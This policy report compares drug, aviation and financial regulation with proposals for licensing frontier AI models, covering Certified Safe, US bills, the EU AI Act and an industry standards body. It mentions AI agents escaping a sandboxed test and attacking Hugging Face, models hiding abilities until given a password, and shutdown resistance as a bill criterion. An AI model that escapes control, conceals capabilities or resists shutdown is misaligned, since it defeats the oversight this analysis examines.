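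An AI model might meet a risk limit that would be acceptable for a drug and still be too dangerous. If a drug has a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing liver failure, a doctor who treats 1,000 patients should expect about one case, and the other patients are unharmed. Now suppose that 1,000 groups are able and willing to misuse a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and one success could kill people everywhere. The number of capable groups is a guess, and most of them would probably never try. But a regulator has to limit the chance that a catastrophe happens at all, so the acceptable risk for each attempt must be much lower.

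More tests can't entirely solve this problem. The volunteers in a good drug trial resemble the patients who will later take the drug, but no one knows what a representative sample of future attacks would look like. A million attempts using last year's methods may reveal little about a method invented next year.

AI testers can't stage a catastrophe, so they measure something related to it, such as whether a model gives correct answers about dangerous viruses. Similarly, drug regulators often approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Researchers can later check whether the patients whose tumours shrank did live longer, but nobody can check how well a score on a virus test predicts an AI catastrophe, because there have been none to study.

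### Was drug testing ready for a veto?

One reply is that the FDA didn't wait for good science either. When thalidomide's American distributor applied for approval in 1960, the law still let companies decide how to test their drugs. Tutt describes the distributor's clinical testing as "almost comically slipshod", without a single controlled trial. The modern system of trials developed alongside the FDA's veto, with help from statisticians and from cancer researchers at the National Cancer Institute.

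The veto may also have helped to create the science, since it gives companies a reason to invent better tests and the regulator learns from every application. The AI Now Institute credits the FDA with building a field of expertise in this way. The physician estimates that drug companies now spend 50–90% of their research budgets on safety and quality, compared with a few per cent at AI developers. The estimate is very rough, and the drug figure includes trials of whether a drug works and the cost of abandoned drugs. Still, the difference is probably too large to result only from how the physician counted.

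The history is encouraging, but the early FDA had an easier job. The 1937 elixir contained a known poison that a simple animal test would have exposed. A regulator with crude methods could prevent such disasters while it learned to detect subtler ones. If the first great danger from AI is a subtle one, a young regulator might approve the model and create false confidence. Drug regulation also took most of a century to develop, and Stein says that "we don't have a hundred years for AI".

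Yet many of the failures in 2026 were more like the elixir than a subtle side effect. One test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. OpenAI had a working monitoring system and didn't turn it on. An inspector could have noticed either mistake without a mature science of AI risk, and could have withheld permission for the test until someone fixed it. This is the best argument for giving a regulator some power now, though it supports letting the regulator block careless conduct more than having it certify that a model is safe.

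Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a government could start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and use what it learns to design an approval system. The United States did roughly this with medicines, regulating them for 32 years before requiring approval. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that the worst AI accident might happen during the learning period and be impossible to undo. To reduce that risk, a government could introduce the lighter rules for most models and require permission from the start for the few riskiest activities.

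The table shows how the main parts of drug regulation might carry over to AI.

| Part of drug regulation | Nearest AI counterpart | Quality of fit |
|---|---|---|
| The molecule | A model together with its safeguards and tools | Poor, because the package keeps changing |
| The sponsor | The frontier developer | Good for closed models, poor once others modify open weights |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Tests on isolated computers | Fair, because agents have escaped from some of them |
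| Permission to begin human trials | Permission for a large training run, internal deployment or a risky test | Good on timing, but the regulator would have little evidence at first |
| Ethics committee for volunteers | Outside committee that protects people whose systems a test might reach | Good, although those people can't give consent |
| Large clinical trial | Thousands of repeated attempts to make a model misbehave | Good for frequent failures, poor for rare catastrophes |
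| Proof that the drug works | Proof of benefit in a stated use | Good for specific applications, poor for general-purpose models |
| Doctors and insurers | Business customers and their insurers | Poor, because they have little duty to outsiders |
| Reports of side effects | Reports of incidents and near misses | Good, if the law requires them |
| Withdrawal from sale | Switching off access to a model | Very good for closed models, almost useless for downloaded weights |

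## What would government approval of AI models look like?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The US government has nevertheless forced a company to withdraw models, and several bills in Congress would regulate frontier developers. Most of these bills would at best let officials halt a model they had found to be dangerous. An approval system would instead keep a model off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe enough.

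### Permission to train

The most detailed American design for an approval system is *Certified Safe* (2024). It is modeled more on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft, than on the FDA. A hypothetical agency in the Department of Energy, the Federal AI Administration, would have to approve a model at two main points: before training and before deployment.

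Any developer that planned to use more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model would have to apply for approval. No known model was that large in 2024. The agency could also require an application for a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design. For most applications, it would appoint a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials to decide.

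The application for permission to train would cover:

- the model's design, its training data and the planned uses
- the number of operations in each stage of training
- predictions of what the model will be able to do at several points during training, with a range for each
- the precautions during training and early tests, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected
- the security of every data centre that will hold the model, judged by how well-equipped a thief it could keep out

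A developer's predictions of its model's capabilities determine how much protection the agency demands. A developer that overestimates them has to pay for precautions it doesn't need, and one that underestimates them may have to stop training partway. For example, if a model matches the best existing ones after only a third of its training and is still improving quickly, the board could order a pause.

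This gate exists mainly because someone could steal a trained model before its developer sold it. It would also cover large models that a developer never plans to sell. It might have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, depending on how much compute OpenAI used to train it.

### Permission to deploy

While the model trains, the agency writes a list of requirements and the developer plans tests for each one. The FAA's requirements for aircraft are very specific. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 it set for the Airbus A380. A special condition for an AI model that could browse the internet by itself might require it to obey websites' instructions to automated visitors.

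The developer then runs the tests and explains how the results meet each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats some of the tests without necessarily telling the developer which, and can add tests of its own. If the model fails, the developer can either change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask permission for a narrower use.

Approval comes with a list of permitted uses, and any other use is illegal, including use inside the company. The developer must keep testing the model as new tools make it more capable, report accidents and near misses, and admit inspectors. The agency can fine the developer or withdraw the approval, which doesn't need regular renewal.

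The design is weakest in the period between the two gates. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack, and the agency would want results from this kind of test. *Certified Safe* recommends running dangerous tests in protected environments, but OpenAI's agents escaped from one. The agency would see the test plan in advance and could check the isolation, but only if its staff recognised that the test itself was dangerous.

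### Five serious difficulties

*Certified Safe* identifies five problems that could defeat the scheme without much more research.

A developer could evade government approval by secretly copying a model after a supervised training run for its engineers to use, or by submitting one model and releasing another. Volkswagen similarly fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned about them from an employee who defied instructions. Researchers have shown that a model can also hide its abilities until it receives a password. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends strong protection for whistleblowers.

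The second difficulty is writing a complete list of requirements, and the third is finding tests that reliably show whether a model meets them. The FAA can draw on decades of accidents, but an AI agency would have to anticipate dangers nobody has experienced. Also, two safeguards that each pass their own test may fail together.

The fourth difficulty is that a compute threshold becomes a worse measure of danger every year. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The first trend divides the cost of training by about 2.8 each year and the second by about 1.4, so together they divide it by about 4. At that rate, if a model cost $150 million to train in 2024, an equally capable one would cost about $590,000 in 2028 (150 million / 4⁴).

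After those four years, training the same model would take only 1/64 as many operations, so it would fall far below the threshold. Meanwhile, more and more ordinary projects would exceed it. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two days. The agency would want to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, but also to raise it to keep its workload manageable. *Certified Safe* suggests several tiers of scrutiny and a power to move the threshold. These would reduce the workload, but the agency would still need some way to find small models with dangerous abilities.

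The fifth difficulty is delay, which could cost the United States its lead in AI.

The FAA is also a less reassuring model than its safety record suggests, because it can depend dangerously on what a company tells it. *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX abroad, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the plane while Boeing concealed what it knew about an unsafe system. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over the fraud.

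### Other plans for licensing

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* uses the FDA as its model but doesn't offer such a detailed procedure. It emphasises two of the FDA's powers, inspection and compulsory reporting of failures, which could be useful even without a complete list of dangers.

In 2023 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licences for developers of advanced models. To get one, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, overseeing its data and reporting incidents. A new oversight body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of serious failures. In 2025 the two senators proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system without taking part.

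Licensing developers is easier to manage than approving every model, because the agency doesn't have to start again with each release. But it is less precise, since a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model, as the history of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggests.

### Washington changes its mind

In May 2026 the Trump administration seemed to be moving towards some kind of approval. Kevin Hassett, one of the president's main economic advisers, compared the vetting of AI models to the FDA's approval of drugs.

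In June the government used its existing powers to restrict frontier models. Anthropic suspended its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for nearly three weeks after an export-control directive, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government also paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. For a few weeks, federal officials decided which frontier models Americans could use, although no AI law set out the tests a model had to pass.

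The administration still rejected a permanent system. "There will not be an FDA for AI," its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times on 3 July. According to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), he thought an agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress, and he said the government was not in the business of picking winners and losers. That last claim was odd because the government had just taken one company's best models off the market.

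In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published it, so the public couldn't judge whether the tests were any good.

By autumn the administration wanted to look tougher. In late September it had companies sign a voluntary safety accord, and on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Clayton says people want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, but he doesn't want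 to hold developers back.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and advise on new rules that avoid "burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its stated aims emphasize foreign states, criminals and fraud more than accidents at frontier developers. Neither body's announced duties would let it license a model.

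### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with bipartisan support. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

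The proposal would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the order could suspend or restrict a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. This power is broader in one respect than the FDA's veto over sales, because it could reach a research model that nobody planned to sell.

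But the government would have to establish the danger, which would be harder the less anyone knew about the model. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that a model is safe. An approval agency that required 80% would refuse it and wait for more tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same evidence might well be too weak to show that a catastrophe was imminent, so the developer could go ahead.

OpenAI backs the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company also asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates". That phrase could mean that an agency has to approve the test results before release, which would be approval regulation, or only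 that the developer has to finish the tests, which would not.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Amodei called for an agency modelled on the FAA, with power to block unsafe models. Anthropic also published an "Advanced AI Framework" that month, and by October it was privately showing members of Congress a draft bill based on it.

Anthropic's proposed framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger.

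Stopping a model would be difficult. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

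Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* is more hostile and objects that developers could pay the evaluators, though the draft forbids developers from tying the payment to the result.

The high threshold is a bigger problem than the fees. Baker Botts notes that no incident the developers have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The law would cover damage a model threatened to cause, so a judge wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. But even an official who had known about OpenAI's escaping agents in early July might have struggled to show that a $1 billion loss was imminent. The judge is a useful protection against arbitrary officials, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in having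 one after what happened to it in June.

### More radical bills and the new Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a safety agency, and would ban the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. If a model had to meet only one or two of the criteria, existing models might already qualify.

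Other members of Congress want narrower powers. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lead a process for testing and verifying models.

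None of these bills is law. The table compares them with the licensing plans and with the EU's AI Act.

| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | Must a developer get permission first? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Proposal from 2024 | Yes, before large training runs and before use | A new federal agency |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | Proposal from 2023 | Yes, through a licence | A new oversight body |
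| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | No | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | No | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed bill | No | The homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in both houses | All advanced development would pause | The law itself, until a new agency exists |
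| EU AI Act | Law | No | The European Commission |

The November midterm elections improved the prospects for regulation. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

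That isn't enough for Democrats to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass a strong bill. Overriding a Trump veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

The FRONTIER Act will also expire with the old Congress in early January unless it passes before then. Lori Trahan, its main Democratic author, is already reworking it. The original would replace state rules with uniform national ones, but her version would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, so Trahan may have to choose between a stronger bill and one with Republican support.

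### The European approach

The European Union already has a law for frontier models, the AI Act. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning one that could harm the public on a large scale. This threshold is a tenth of the one in *Certified Safe*. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it from theft and reduce serious risks. But it doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model in Europe.

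The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or with independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. Under the Act as passed, from August 2026 it can use these powers and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This gives the Commission stronger powers than American agencies have under any AI law, without delaying every safe model. But as with emergency orders, a developer can release a model first, and the Commission may find the danger only later. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, which is the stage at which the Hugging Face attack took place.

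China has something closer to an approval system. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. But the assessment mostly concerns the content a service might produce, including politically forbidden content. China's system therefore shows that a government can make AI companies wait for permission, but provides little evidence that an agency can recognise a dangerous model.

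### Reporting incidents to the government

Many of the American proposals would require developers to report accidents, and this requirement may be the easiest to pass. Clayton says it is a priority for his task force. He cites a test in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. The applications probably did little harm, but reports of such accidents could help the government notice when agents from several companies make the same kind of mistake.

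Some reporting is already mandatory. The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. In California, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. California generally counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so most of the 80-odd escapes that OpenAI later admitted to the state may not have qualified. Senator Maria Cantwell's federal policy framework would count loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of important safeguards. *Certified Safe* also proposes collecting reports of near misses, as aviation regulators do.

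Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. A good reporting system would therefore also accept reports from victims and require developers to keep records that investigators could check against those reports.

### Would approval do more harm than good?

The most common objection to approval is delay. *Certified Safe* proposes reducing delay by writing the requirements during training and checking test results as they arrive. But its calculations assume that each developer releases a new generation every one or two years. The five American frontier developers released 46 notable models in 2025, nearly one a week. If every model needed a three-month review, the agency would have 11 or 12 reviews open at a time. That's manageable, but a developer could lose several months' sales with each review, and its customers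 would wait longer for improvements.

If all domestic developers face the same wait for approval, none falls behind the others, but they could all fall behind foreign developers. *Certified Safe* concedes that approval rules have held back American nuclear power, although people dispute how much of the industry's decline those rules explain. A shorter review for minor changes would help if the agency could tell which changes were minor.

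Approval might also protect today's leading companies from newcomers. *Certified Safe* treats this as a fairly easy problem, because very few companies can afford to train models above the threshold and the government could subsidise those that struggle with the cost of applying. This is convincing in the short term. But if equally capable models become four times cheaper to train each year, a regulator that wants to catch all the dangerous ones will eventually have to regulate universities and start-ups too. Large companies would then have an advantage, since regulators tend to ask less of applicants they already know.

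Foreign models are harder to regulate. An American agency could forbid the sale of an unapproved Chinese model in the United States, but it couldn't stop the developer from training it or using it elsewhere. Control over chip exports gives the United States some leverage. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped by then. Exporting chips on this scale would weaken a strict approval policy at home.

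For open-weight models, the agency has to decide before release, since it can't recall the weights afterwards. *Certified Safe* proposes testing such a model under the conditions its users will have, including retraining it to remove its safeguards. If the model is dangerous without them, the agency should not let the developer publish the weights. This would prevent some harm, but it would also deprive outside researchers of the models they can study most freely, and people could still download a similar model from a developer abroad.

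The agency would struggle to find experts. Only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government when *Certified Safe* appeared. The FAA has more than 1,400 staff for certifying aircraft, but an AI agency could start with far fewer. For example, 12 reviews with 20 specialists each would need 240 people. Even at $1 million a person, that would cost $240 million a year, or about 0.5% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. A fee on developers could easily cover this, but Congress would have to allow salaries far above the usual government scale.

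*Certified Safe* suggests that trusted developers could do more of the technical work themselves. The regulator would need fewer staff, but its review would be less independent. The FAA similarly let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

Political misuse is harder to prevent with money or expertise. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. A president willing to intervene in companies this way could use an approval agency to reward friends and punish critics whenever a new model came up for review.

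Defenders of approval can reply that the events of June happened without an approval agency. A law could limit officials' discretion by requiring them to publish their tests, give written reasons and defend a refusal in court. Fixed terms for board members would also make it harder for a president to replace them after an unwelcome decision. These protections are worth having, but they depend on courts and officials being willing to resist the president. If Congress doubts that they will, it has good reason to prefer an emergency power that needs a judge's approval, even though it would stop fewer dangerous models.

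## Could an industry-funded standards body do the reviewing?

A government agency for frontier models would have trouble matching the developers' salaries, and a president could use it as a political weapon. A *self-regulatory organisation* might reduce both problems. This private, industry-funded body writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the usual model for AI is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

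### How FINRA works

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join FINRA. A firm that loses its membership generally has to close its brokerage business, so members take the rules seriously. FINRA oversees roughly 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It has about 4,000 staff and spends more than $1 billion a year, which it raises mainly through fees based on each firm's revenue, trading and number of brokers.

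FINRA writes rules for brokers, such as how they may advertise and what they may recommend to customers. Its inspectors examine each firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest firms every year. They can demand documents and testimony. If FINRA brings a case, a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears it and can fine, suspend or expel the firm.

The SEC can overrule FINRA on almost all of this. It must approve most new rules after public comment, and it can change existing ones. A firm that loses its case can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body can't use so much power without public supervision.

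### How well does FINRA discipline its members?

FINRA imposed its largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood in 2021 for misleading customers and for failures such as long outages. That was about 6% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue. The same share of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $2 billion, so fines on this scale would matter even to a frontier developer.

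The evidence on individual brokers is less favorable. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and previous offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. The researchers could measure this only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, and AI developers don't publish comparable records for their models.

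FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, missed a problem that involved many of its most powerful members. Dealers at the time quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at their customers' expense. The SEC censured the association in 1996, and the association had to commit $100 million to better supervision.

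A public supervisor doesn't catch everything either. Both FINRA and the SEC received warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud before it collapsed in 2009, but neither acted in time. In the dealers' case, though, the SEC could force the private regulator to improve.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Google had published a similar plan in June, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026).

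Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as frontier-class. Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

A benchmark threshold could catch a small but very capable model that a compute threshold would miss. However, the body would regularly update the benchmarks as AI improves. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that today's dangerous hacking abilities could appear in open-source models within 18 months. If the thresholds had risen by then, those models might be exempt even though they were just as dangerous. The body would therefore need a second, fixed threshold for dangerous abilities.

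At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or other serious threats. It would also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and check that people could read the model's reasoning. Developers would help write the first tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It might update them every three months.

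Industry would probably provide most of the standards body's money, and the body would need enough to hire leading experts and pay for large-scale testing. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This would turn the scheme into approval regulation. Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide that the tests were ready, and only a law could bind a developer that refused to take part. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers "if deemed necessary", but he doesn't say who would decide this.

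The plan is quick compared with drug approval, but thirty days is short for finding rare or subtle failures. More seriously, the review comes just before release, so it would miss research models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who endorsed it

Within a day the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the plan, according to TechCentral, though none promised to submit a model. Microsoft's Satya Nadella called it "an important piece". OpenAI's Sam Altman signalled support and had already called for an international forum led by the United States. Elon Musk, whose xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group, called it "certainly a good starting point for discussions". Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency.

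The companies had a commercial reason to want predictable rules, because in June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without any published procedure for doing so. But TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan would not change the export-control powers behind that order, so a developer could pass every test and still be forced to withdraw its model overnight.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

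Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027.

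The companies had wanted a federal partner. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public–private regulator, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's report. The White House then told the three companies to agree within the industry first. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of the first round of assessments.

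Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest English account of the plan for SAFA. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also define what the developers' voluntary promises mean in practice, which could be useful because each company currently interprets its own. The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

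One possible chief executive was Sriram Krishnan, the former White House adviser who had ruled out an "FDA for AI". A possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, already advised the government's testing centre and sat on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

As of early December 2026, no credible source had reported that SAFA had launched. In September, Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

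In a voluntary accord with the White House, the companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines come from a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If the companies meet them, they will probably choose their auditors before SAFA has decided who is qualified.

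### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of standard in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the industry to limit how far AI can surpass people, and to raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want each developer to show that its safeguards are good enough before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model reliably.

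OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. If a model gives the correct pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing each time among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

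Developers would need to agree on how to measure this. Suppose two models predict a whole text equally well, but one divides it into 100 short pieces and the other into 50 longer ones. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has one of 16, because 4¹⁰⁰ equals 16⁵⁰. Measuring per letter would remove this problem. Developers could still improve their scores by training on the test text, so an outsider would have to keep that text secret.

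OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code. Perplexity measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack.

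The best part of the proposal is that developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards before building a more capable model, so the requirement would also cover models they never release. But OpenAI doesn't say who would judge the evidence or what would happen to a company that ignored the threshold.

### What remains without a public supervisor

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and the reported plan for SAFA.

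| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary at first | Undecided |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None planned |
| Main check on members | Regular inspections | Tests before release | Outside tests; its own role undecided |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion from the brokerage business | Exclusion from the American market, once review is compulsory | Not announced |
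| Appeal to a public body | SEC, then the courts | Not specified | Not announced |

Without a law or a supervisor, SAFA could still do useful work by writing standards, certifying auditors and helping companies learn from each other's accidents. But a member that disliked a rule could probably leave. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, who says that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He argues that international financial bodies succeeded because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them.

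Ordinary law could help enforce SAFA's standards. Members could sign contracts that let SAFA inspect and fine them, and a court could enforce those contracts. If a developer claimed to meet the standards but didn't, a state could sue it for misleading the public, as California has sued OpenAI over its claims about testing. Neither method would apply to a company that never joined.

### Can rivals discipline each other?

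FINRA has thousands of members, so it could lose any one of them without much harm. If SAFA's three founders shared its costs equally, each would provide a third of the budget, and a threat to leave would be hard to ignore. FINRA usually has people from the industry help judge each case. With only three members, SAFA would have to draw them from the accused company's direct competitors, who might be harsh to gain an advantage or lenient because they could be accused next. Google also owns a large stake in Anthropic and sells it compute. Independent judges would avoid some of these conflicts, but they would still depend on the members for money.

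The nuclear industry is a more hopeful example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that the institute worked partly because every company knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. The institute shared its ratings with the companies' chief executives, who put pressure on the worst performers.

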